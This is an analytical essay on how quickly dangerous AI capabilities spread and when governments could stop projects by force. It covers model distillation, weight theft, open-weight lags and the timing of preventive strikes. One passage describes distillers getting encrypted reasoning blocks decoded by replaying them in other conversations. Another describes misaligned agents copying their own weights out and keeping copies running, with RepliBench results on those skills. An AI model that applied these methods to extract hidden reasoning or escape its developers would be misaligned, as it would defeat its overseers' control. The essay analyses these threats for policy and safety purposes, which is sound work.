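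Parts of the advisory are careless. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list existed. Later updates to R1 and V3 may explain some of the discrepancies, but the dates cannot all be right. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly exploited, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

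OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a more technical campaign. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning by sending it to the customer's program as an encrypted block, which the program returns with the next request. The distillers copied blocks from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out the contents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests in two days in July. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. Independent researchers had found that the same kind of trick worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could no longer repeat it after reporting it.

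### What the accused say, and what is unproven

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American advisory groundless. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. DeepSeek and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about particular accusations.

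Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and is not illegal in itself. Most of the dispute is about false accounts and broken terms of service. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials said in talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing specific.

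No one outside the American companies and agencies has been able to check the server logs. OpenAI linked a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Reuters, however, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers and companies openly describing distillation of American models. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model (Mediafax, *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*).

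It is much harder to tell how far Chinese companies depend on distillation. CNAS says a direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that outsiders have neither the data nor the base model. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and designs also explain the companies' progress. The American accounts make a good case that several companies collected outputs on a large scale, but they don't establish that these companies would be far behind without those outputs.

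The six companies have offices, staff and large data centres, and an intelligence service already knows where they are, so an enforcer would not have to search for them. They affect the window for stopping projects by force mainly because most of them publish their models' weights.

### A distiller needs a teacher

A distiller can learn a capability only after someone else has built it and offered access. A student model trained with reinforcement learning can outperform its teacher on some tasks, because the training rewards any correct solution, including ones the teacher would have missed. But a developer whose model goes beyond its teacher has to make the discoveries and pay for them itself. DeepSeek's R1 paper similarly concludes that progress past the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

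The leaders therefore have some control over how quickly others follow. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for six months before selling it. Distillers cannot train on its outputs during that time, and if they then need four months to match it, they are ten months behind. Estimates of how fast followers catch up come mostly from years in which the leading companies sold their best models to almost anyone. If the companies stopped doing so, followers might slow down, though they would still benefit from cheaper chips and published research.

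In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers but made it refuse advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to give the full hacking functions only to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month and at first restricted access to the whole model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

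OpenAI's approach protects one skill and leaves the rest of the model open to distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats an unconfirmed claim by anonymous sources that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train new models, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. If the number stands for 17 October, as it usually would in DeepSeek's version names, the company had about six weeks to do this. A company that distilled Astra's programming skill into its own model could then use reinforcement learning to teach that model hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test machine worked. Refusals may therefore delay the spread of hacking ability more than they prevent it.

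Google's approach makes distillation harder to hide. The accounts that Anthropic banned in February averaged about 700 exchanges each, which is normal for a busy customer. To collect the same total through 100 approved customers, a distiller would need about 165,000 exchanges from each. Vetting customers protects less against someone who needs only a few good examples, such as the thousand that Muennighoff's team needed.

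Developers can also defend a model that they sell widely. Anthropic says that new measures, chiefly to protect Claude's reasoning traces, have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. This estimate covers only the distillation that Anthropic can detect. Even if the figure is right, the same cut to February's volumes would leave 1.5 to 40 billion tokens, compared with 6.4 billion tokens in R1's worked examples. The same anonymous sources say that the Chinese companies turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had become harder to distil. If that is true, one company's defences protect its own model but do little to slow the spread while a comparable model is for sale elsewhere.

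Every restriction costs the developer money. Anthropic said publicly that it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up far more, and leading companies need revenue to pay for their next training runs. Secrecy also makes enforcement harder in one respect. If the most dangerous models are never sold, outsiders cannot test them, and a government may not learn that a dangerous capability exists until a second company has it.

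### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, including any skill the public version refuses to use. Keeping a model internal prevents distillation but not theft, which makes theft more attractive.

The weights of a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Yet a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take up only 500 GB, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in 67 minutes. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and may never notice the theft. It also cannot keep the weights only in offline storage, because every group of servers that runs the model needs them in memory.

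One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. Suppose a data centre sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. If its owner capped all outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about 35 hours to send the file. That might be long enough for someone to notice, but the cap wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a portable drive.

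RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states' cyber agencies |
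| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for disloyal employees. They judged that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. A model that could decide a contest between great powers would need that protection, since each rival would presumably make stealing it a top priority.

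People with legitimate access have already leaked less valuable models. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

The risk of theft grows with the number of builders. Suppose each company with a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With three companies, the chance of at least one theft that year is 14 per cent. With ten it is 40 per cent, and with thirty 79 per cent. The real figures could be higher, because a thief can look for the company with the weakest security. Each cloud provider or overseas data centre that holds a copy is another possible target.

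An enforcer's options after a theft depend on the thief. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them secret, so the theft may add only one builder, but that builder is hard to coerce and no longer needs a large training run. If a thief posts the weights online, the result is the same as an open release.

### Models that copy themselves

A model might also steal its own weights. AI companies increasingly use models as agents, which work through long tasks by running programs and using other computers. A misaligned agent with access to its own weights might send them to an outside machine and start a copy there, which researchers call self-replication.

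AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested models on the necessary skills: obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a secured system, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 of 20. The models could rent servers and copy weights past simple defences, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

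Allowing ten tries is generous, because a model with only a 7 per cent chance on each independent try has about even odds of succeeding at least once. In a real attempt, the first failure might alert the developer. AISI also tested most of the skills separately, in artificial settings, so the results don't show that a model could combine them against a company that was watching. The testers told the models to do the tasks, so the results don't show whether a model would try this unprompted.

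In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said that models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, though it still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the 2025 results probably understate what current ones can do.

A model that escaped would be harder to stop than a project in a known building, but it would start with few resources. Each full-speed copy of a trillion-parameter model would need its own expensive server, which the model would have to rent or hijack. Companies that rent out AI servers could refuse customers they cannot identify and shut down copies they find. They would have the best chance of stopping the model early, while there are few copies. They could not shut down copies on hijacked machines or on servers whose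 owners want the model to keep running.

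## How long preemption stays feasible

A government can use force to keep a dangerous capability from spreading only until one of three things happens: too many actors become able to train a model with the capability, a developer publishes an open-weight model that has it, or someone obtains a copy by distillation or theft. Each additional project makes it more likely that at least one will avoid being stopped, so how many actors are too many depends on how much risk the government will accept.

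The window opens when someone able to act recognises the capability, which may be months after a model first has it. The government then needs more time to gather evidence, make a decision and carry it out. Counting in months from the public launch of the first model with the capability,

usable time = min(T, O, S) − R − D

where T is when enough actors can train the capability, O is when an open-weight equivalent appears, S is when a copy escapes by distillation or theft, R is when the government recognises the capability, and D is the time it takes to gather evidence, decide and act. If the result is negative, the government is ready only after the window has closed.

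### A worked example

Suppose T is 24 to 72 months, roughly what the cost formula gives for actors with a hundredth to a thousandth of the necessary budget. Suppose also that O is 4 to 7 months, the lag AISI measured in hacking, and that nobody steals a copy sooner. If the government recognises the capability on launch day and needs six months to decide and act, the usable time is between 4 − 6 = −2 months and 7 − 6 = 1 month.

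T does not affect this result, because the open release comes first. If training costs fell half as fast, T would double, but the government would have no more time to act. The most urgent target is therefore the developer that is a few months behind the leader and publishes its model's weights. The government may not know in advance which developer that will be.

The expected date is also earlier when several developers could publish. If four developers were each equally likely to publish an equivalent at any time in the next 12 months, independently of each other, the first would do so after 2.4 months on average. Persuading one of them to hold back would raise that average only to 3 months.

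The six months for D is an assumption. No government has yet stopped a frontier AI project by force, so there is no record of how long it takes.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The spread of one hacking capability in 2026 gives real dates for part of this calculation. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with similar abilities had arrived, and that one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had open weights.

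In Anthropic's tests on Google Chrome vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is too small to show either model is better. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

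Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. A government that started preparing on the day of the announcement and needed six months would have been ready on 7 October, at least five weeks too late. CAISI's assessment of the model did not appear until 17 September.

Officials can assess a model faster when they already have suitable tests. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. But Moonshot had said it would publish the weights by 27 July, so a government that waited for the assessment would have had four days to act on it. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot released the weights.

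Developers can keep preemption feasible for longer by delaying a release. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai still published the weights within the month.

### When governments find out late

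Anthropic made Mythos Preview's capabilities easy to recognize by announcing them. A government that relies on its own tests may discover a new capability much later, because only a hard enough test will reveal it. AISI spent five months, about as long as open models take to catch up, designing, building and securing its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. An OpenAI model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

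GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, went on sale in early September, and AISI published the result on 1 December. If an open equivalent follows Astra by 4 to 7 months, it will appear between January and April 2027. A government that began its six months of preparation when AISI published would not be ready until June. It could have begun in September if it had been willing to rely on OpenAI, which was already blocking advanced hacking requests.

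Officials could also disagree about what the result shows. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. But the network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off some of the Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI still regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. A minister asked to approve a raid or an air strike would want to settle such questions first, which would take time.

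Felix Choussat, who compares AI with cryptography, is unsure whether officials would react quickly enough. In a reply to a reader, he says that the speed of progress might surprise governments, or that chip companies might lobby them into doing nothing. But he also thinks security agencies would find it hard to leave a strategically important capability in private hands once someone had demonstrated it.

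### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the worked example under different assumptions. All figures are in months, and a negative figure for recognition means the government knows before the public launch.

| Scenario | Window closes | Recognition | Decision and action | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 to 7 | 0 | 6 | −2 to 1 |
| Government recognises the capability three months late | 4 to 7 | 3 | 6 | −5 to −2 |
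| Six months of secrecy, and the government knows from the start | 4 to 7 | −6 | 6 | 4 to 7 |
| Government has already decided what to do | 4 to 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| Open models lag twice as far in this capability | 8 to 14 | 0 | 6 | 2 to 8 |
| No open equivalent, and a theft after one year | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| No open equivalent and no theft | 24 to 72 | 0 | 6 | 18 to 66 |

Secrecy before launch helps only if the government knows about the model while it is secret, which requires inspectors or informants inside the company, and if the followers depend on the launch, for example because they need to distil the new model. If the followers would have made the same discoveries anyway, they keep working during the six secret months, and an open equivalent could appear within a month of the launch or before it. A government that knew from the start would then again have −2 to 1 months to spare,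 and one that found out at the launch would be five to eight months too late.

Preemption stays feasible longest only if nobody publishes an equivalent model, either because the developers hold back or because none can match the capability. Theft then becomes the main uncertainty. If three companies have the model and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing it in any year, the chance that nobody steals it is 74 per cent over two years and 40 per cent over six.

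A stolen capability can do harm even when its owner knows about the theft and warns people. Choussat gives the example of an attack tool for Microsoft Windows that hackers stole from America's National Security Agency and released in 2017. The agency had warned Microsoft roughly a month before the release, giving it time to prepare a fix. Russian hackers still used the tool against Ukraine that summer and caused more than $10 billion of damage.

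### Choussat's "nonproliferation window"

In a 2025 essay on the falling cost of AI, Choussat uses "nonproliferation window" for the period when a powerful capability is achievable but not yet cheap to obtain. While only the largest companies have the capability, a government can find out whether it favours attackers and decide how strictly to control it. GovAI's "critical period" is much the same idea.

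Choussat thinks secrecy and limits on chip sales can prolong the period when preemption is feasible, but only until others make the same discoveries or build their own chips. He thinks a permanent solution requires active enforcement against other developers.

His main example is an AI that can do science as well as a human expert and could also advise someone making a biological weapon. He takes its training requirement from a 2023 estimate by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of 10^35 FLOP, roughly ten billion times the compute used for GPT-4.

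In their method, a hypothetical judge reads a scientific paper and tries to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. A better model leaves fainter clues, so the judge has to read more. Choussat compares this to testing a coin. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, it takes 168 flips to be 90 per cent sure that it is biased, but at 51 per cent it takes more than 16,000.

For a language model, the clue in each token is, on average, the amount d by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. An ideal judge therefore needs about

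ln(10) / d tokens

to reach odds of ten to one. Scaling laws predict how d shrinks as compute grows. After an allowance for human judges being less perceptive than an ideal one, the estimate is the compute at which a paper is too short to give the AI away.

Choussat expects a leading company to be able to afford the training run by the early 2030s, and the price to fall to a few million dollars by the end of the 2030s. He imagines a start-up doing the run in 2035 with $110 million. On these dates, falling costs alone would let a start-up do the run about four years after the first company.

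The prices don't fit the full 10^35 FLOP. Choussat assumes a chip cost $5,000 in 2023 and later gains stop at about 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms, or 2.5 million-fold together. If the chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second for three years, a dollar buys about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. With all the later gains, 10^35 FLOP would still cost about $2 billion. A price of a few million dollars makes sense only if the real requirement is at least several hundred times lower.

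The true figure may well be lower than 10^35, which is an upper bound. The method estimates what it would take to imitate scientists by training current kinds of model on more data, and developers may find more efficient ways. Choussat points out that human scientists don't have to read billions of papers before they can write one. Epoch AI, which built a forecasting model on the same method, says that the model's outputs are not the overall view of the researchers who built it on when such AI will arrive. Even the upper bound depends on scaling laws continuing to hold for training runs billions of times larger than any used to fit them.

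Existing models do some of what Choussat fears. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They used about a billionth of 10^35 FLOP. But answering questions is only part of a scientist's job. When Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The bound may therefore still be relevant to an AI that replaces scientists, but an AI that gives dangerous advice needs much less compute.

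If dangerous AI takes fewer resources to build, the period when preemption is feasible starts sooner and may also be shorter. The leading companies would reach the capability with smaller budgets, so other actors would have less catching up to do.

Choussat's own evidence suggests that leaked and open models, rather than training costs, will end the period when preemption is feasible. In his story about 2035, thieves steal the start-up's model and sell it, and a buyer eventually posts it online. He also notes how closely open models follow closed ones. But he expects the leaders to pull away once AI systems do much of the research, which would lengthen every lag.

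### Average lag and dangerous abilities

A country's average lag across many benchmarks can differ from its lag in the ability that matters. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but never took full control of the target in 41 Chrome tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, a capability that companies refuse to sell could take longer to spread than general benchmarks imply.

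The extra time may not last, since GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on similar tasks only weeks later. GLM-5.3's measured lag also depends on the test. The Chrome comparison suggests less than five months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several hacking benchmarks and gets six to seven. If deciding to act takes six months, preemption would come too late under the first estimate and have up to a month left under the second.

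The gap between open-weight and restricted models may be larger on harder tasks. In November 2026 the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model with open weights achieved 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27.

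There is less evidence about biology, where the harm could be much worse. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in biology too, and that it refused none of the biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon. To know how long it has, a government would need to measure each dangerous ability separately, including in unreleased models.

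### Where the window has already closed

Preemption is probably no longer feasible for ordinary hacking with AI. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, often giving them only vague instructions. Uren thinks the same man could now use an open model on his own machine, and calls the effort to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle".

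GLM-5.3 extended this to more advanced attacks. In one test, a smaller version of the model combined two known Chrome vulnerabilities into a working attack, using 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

No catastrophe followed immediately. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, because a leak would have sped up existing problems without creating a new kind. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October, he largely kept this view but said he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

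This experience is evidence of how quickly capabilities spread, but it is little evidence of whether governments would use force in time against a greater danger. No government had much reason to attack a company over GLM-5.3. Governments might decide faster about a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, but if its weights came out on the same schedule, taking six months to decide would still be too slow.

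### Systems that need the largest data centres

Some dangerous AI systems may always need more than a few servers. If a system needs the whole of one of the world's largest data centres to do harm, publishing its weights creates few new builders, and preemption might seem likely to stay feasible for decades.

Keeping a fixed level of capability out of reach for 20 years would require progress to slow enormously. An actor with a thousandth of the necessary budget would have to wait that long only if the cost fell by no more than a factor of 1.41 a year. Cheaper chips alone have achieved that rate, so better algorithms would have to contribute nothing. A smaller disadvantage disappears sooner. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, that gap amounts to a delay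 of about 14 months. If it falls threefold a year, the delay is about two and a half years.

Running the system also gets easier. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a fixed number of agents takes up a shrinking share of that capacity. Models are getting larger, but not fast enough to offset this growth. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, fit on three eight-GPU servers, compared with one for Kimi K2.5.

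Preemption could more plausibly stay feasible for decades when the danger comes from being ahead, as with an AI workforce meant to outproduce a rival state's. Few actors can keep up with the leaders, so the enforcer has plenty of time to act, but the target also has time to disperse and harden its data centres.

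## The case for acting earlier

If a government would be too slow to act once a dangerous capability appeared, it could act before the capability exists. It would have fewer targets and more time, but it would be acting on a forecast. Some writers think the leader in AI should do this, while others think it will do so whether or not it should.

### Herd's argument

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) assumes that developers have solved the technical side of alignment. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them, because the people who run AI projects enjoy power and because an obedient system is probably easier to build than one that pursues the good of humanity. The danger then comes from the people who give the orders.

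He also assumes that AI improves fairly gradually, so the first AGI has no microscopic robots that could melt the world's GPUs. To stop other projects, it would have to break into their computers, sabotage them, and then watch the whole world for new ones. That could fail or set off a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try. If they don't, other companies and governments build AGIs too, and those systems soon become able to redesign themselves to be more intelligent (recursive self-improvement).

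Anyone who controls such a system can order it to hide, improve itself, build factories out of sight and attack when it is strong enough. Herd thinks whoever does this first probably wins, because it is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to stop one. He compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. People who play repeatedly can punish a betrayal in the next round, but AGI holders would play only once because the losers could not punish anyone. The number of players would also keep growing.

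The number of holders matters even if nearly all of them are peaceful. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance each year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 26 per cent with three holders, 60 per cent with nine and 95 per cent with thirty. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Herd notes that the nuclear standoff has had no more participants than that. Independence is a crude assumption, because fear of retaliation could deter all the holders, or fear of being attacked first could lead them all to attack.

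Herd originally thought that the first holders of AGI would probably let it spread. Two days after posting the essay, having argued with his readers, he added a prediction that the first groups would probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AGI spread, even at great risk, because the danger now seemed so obvious. He hopes the first governments to hold AGI will take a gentler course by declaring a worldwide moratorium, enforcing it with as little force as possible, and sharing the benefits. He thinks a handful of governments with such systems could coexist for a time, though not indefinitely.

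### A reader's objection

One reader replied that Herd cannot claim both that the first attacker wins and that a pivotal act, one that stops everyone else from building AGI, is too hard. Even after a successful attack, an attacker that could not stop others from building new systems could be displaced by them. So if the first attacker does win, its attack was a pivotal act, and such an act cannot be all that hard.

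Herd accepted that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. He argued that if progress is gradual, a pivotal act would probably be bloody, so decent people would delay it, perhaps until it would be even bloodier. Someone with selfish aims would order it more readily. He concluded that the worst actor tends to attack first and so control the future.

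This answers the objection but changes the argument, which now depends on who is willing to stop the others rather than on whether a first holder could. The revision also weakens the prediction that the first holders will act, because they may be the scrupulous people who hesitate. It still gives scrupulous people a reason to act sooner than they would like.

The claim that the first attacker probably wins has the least support. It depends on something like Tyre's conditions, namely that conflict favours the attacker or the smarter side and that the weapons are cheap or easy to hide. A reader of another essay on pivotal acts argued that deterrence and bargaining can keep the peace even when attack is easier than defence, and that a careful project could use a lead to strengthen everyone's defences. If that is right, extra holders of the technology are less dangerous and the first one has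 less need to hurry.

### When to act

Suppose an enforcer accepts that it may have to use force against a project. It still has to choose when. Let q(t) be the probability, on the evidence available at time t, that the project is truly dangerous, and s(t) the chance that an attempt to stop it then would succeed. K is the cost of the attempt, including any retaliation, and D is the harm that a success would avert if the project is dangerous. The expected benefit is q(t) × s(t) × D, so the attempt is worth making only if

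q(t) × s(t) > K/D

Over time, q may rise because evidence accumulates, while s falls because projects multiply and spread out. The figures below are invented to show how the two interact.

| Moment | Probability of danger (q) | Chance of success (s) | q × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Midway | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If K and D stay constant and K/D is 0.05, only the midway attempt is worth making. Between the early and midway points, the probability of danger rises fivefold while the chance of success only halves, so the product of the two grows. By the late point, the probability of danger has risen another 2.4 times, but the chance of success has fallen to an eighth, so the product is smaller. The product peaks when the probability of danger stops rising faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of success falls.

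If K/D is above 0.10, the enforcer should never act, because acting at any time would leave it worse off. The window closes just as fast for this enforcer as for one with a lower K/D, but it has no reason to hurry.

Now suppose the chance of success falls faster, from 0.8 early to 0.1 midway and 0.01 late. The products become 0.04, 0.025 and 0.006. The early moment is now the best of the three, but its product is less than half the midway product in the previous case. If K/D is 0.05, all three products are now below it, so the best choice changes from acting midway to not acting at all.

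These comparisons leave out one advantage of waiting, which is that new evidence may clear the project. An enforcer that now sees a 5 per cent chance of danger might have a one in five chance of finding evidence that raises it to 25 per cent, and a four in five chance of learning that the project is harmless. The expected probability is still 5 per cent, as it should be.

Acting early is then worth 0.04D − K. Waiting, and acting only if the evidence gets worse, is worth 0.2 × (0.10D − K), or 0.02D − 0.2K. Waiting halves the expected benefit but reduces the expected downside by four-fifths, so it is better whenever K/D exceeds 0.025. The same calculation for the faster close gives the last column below.

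| K/D | Best policy if the window closes slowly | Best policy if it closes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | Act early | Act early |
| 0.025 to 0.04 | Wait, then act if the evidence gets worse | Act early |
| 0.04 to 0.10 | Wait, then act if the evidence gets worse | Never act |
| Above 0.10 | Never act | Never act |

A faster close therefore favours early action only if the enforcer's K/D is already low. People who agree on how quickly AI is spreading can still disagree on whether to strike, because they disagree about K/D.

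### How large K/D is

Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills 500 million people. The expected death toll is 10 million. If the project threatens all eight billion people, K/D is about 0.001 and the rule favours acting early. If it threatens a pandemic that would kill 100 million, K/D is 0.10, and a strike at the best moment in the first table would only break even.

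People who expect extinction can therefore make almost any strike look worthwhile. But D is only the harm that a successful strike would avert, and stopping one project averts little if another builds the same system soon afterwards. Yudkowsky himself expects five more builders within two years of the first. If a strike on the leader only delays the catastrophe by two years, D is the value of those two years and of whatever people manage to do with them. The enforcer can count all eight billion lives only if it can also stop the later builders.

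K and D also change over time, so the enforcer has to compare q × s × D − K at different times. Suppose D is 100 and q × s is 0.04 early and 0.10 midway. If the downside of acting, K, is 1 early but 8 midway because the target's owner has had time to prepare retaliation, the early attempt is worth 3 and the midway attempt 2, so acting early is better despite the lower q × s. But if K is 6 early, because no ally accepts such thin evidence, and 4 midway, the early attempt is worth −2 and the midway attempt 6, so waiting is better.

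Either pattern could hold for AI. Rivals may become more dangerous to attack as their own AI improves, which favours early action, but waiting for better evidence would bring allies and a stronger legal case. D could fall if defenders use the time well, or rise if each new generation of AI can do more damage.

The harm done by enforcement also depends on the method. A court order that pauses a company's training run for a month does a small fraction of the harm of an air strike, and the company can resume if the fears prove groundless. A court order might therefore be justified much earlier, while the evidence is still too weak to justify a strike. But this option is mostly limited to projects on the enforcer's own territory.

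### Control is easiest when the evidence is weakest

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher David Collingridge described what writers on technology policy call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

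Preemption is especially hard to time against AI. Before a model is trained, the evidence that it will be dangerous is mainly trends in earlier models and theories about later ones. After training, the developer can end all control over the model by publishing its weights, perhaps soon after testing first shows what it can do.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the danger of acting on weak evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to RAND's study of striking first, US leaders promised to hit potential adversaries before they attacked. The United States and its allies then invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. UN inspectors were working in Iraq until days before the invasion, so waiting a few more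 months might well have lowered the estimate of danger, and it would not have made the invaders less able to win.

Governments can ease the dilemma between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until force is less likely to work, because they can gather evidence sooner. Placing inspectors inside laboratories or getting access to models before release would improve the evidence while the chance of success was still high. This would help an enforcer more than speed alone, since an enforcer that acts quickly on weak evidence can still stop a project that isn't dangerous.

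### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor on the outskirts of Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. It attacked before the reactor began operating, and the Israeli government argued that a later attack could have spread radioactive material over the city. The reactor would have been about as easy to hit a year later, but the window for attacking it was closing because K would jump once it was running.

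If success means destroying the building, the raid succeeded completely. Scholars still dispute whether it made an Iraqi bomb less likely.

Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War that followed, thanked the man who had commanded the Israeli air force during the strike for making the American task easier.

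In *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had delayed little. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing an attempt. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but had no dedicated weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein secretly committed to one based on enriching uranium. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

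Both sides can be partly right. The raid closed Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb, but it also seems to have given Iraq a stronger motive to build one and a reason to hide the work. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have ordered a bomb without the raid, but the evidence from inside Iraq makes it hard to treat the raid as a simple success.

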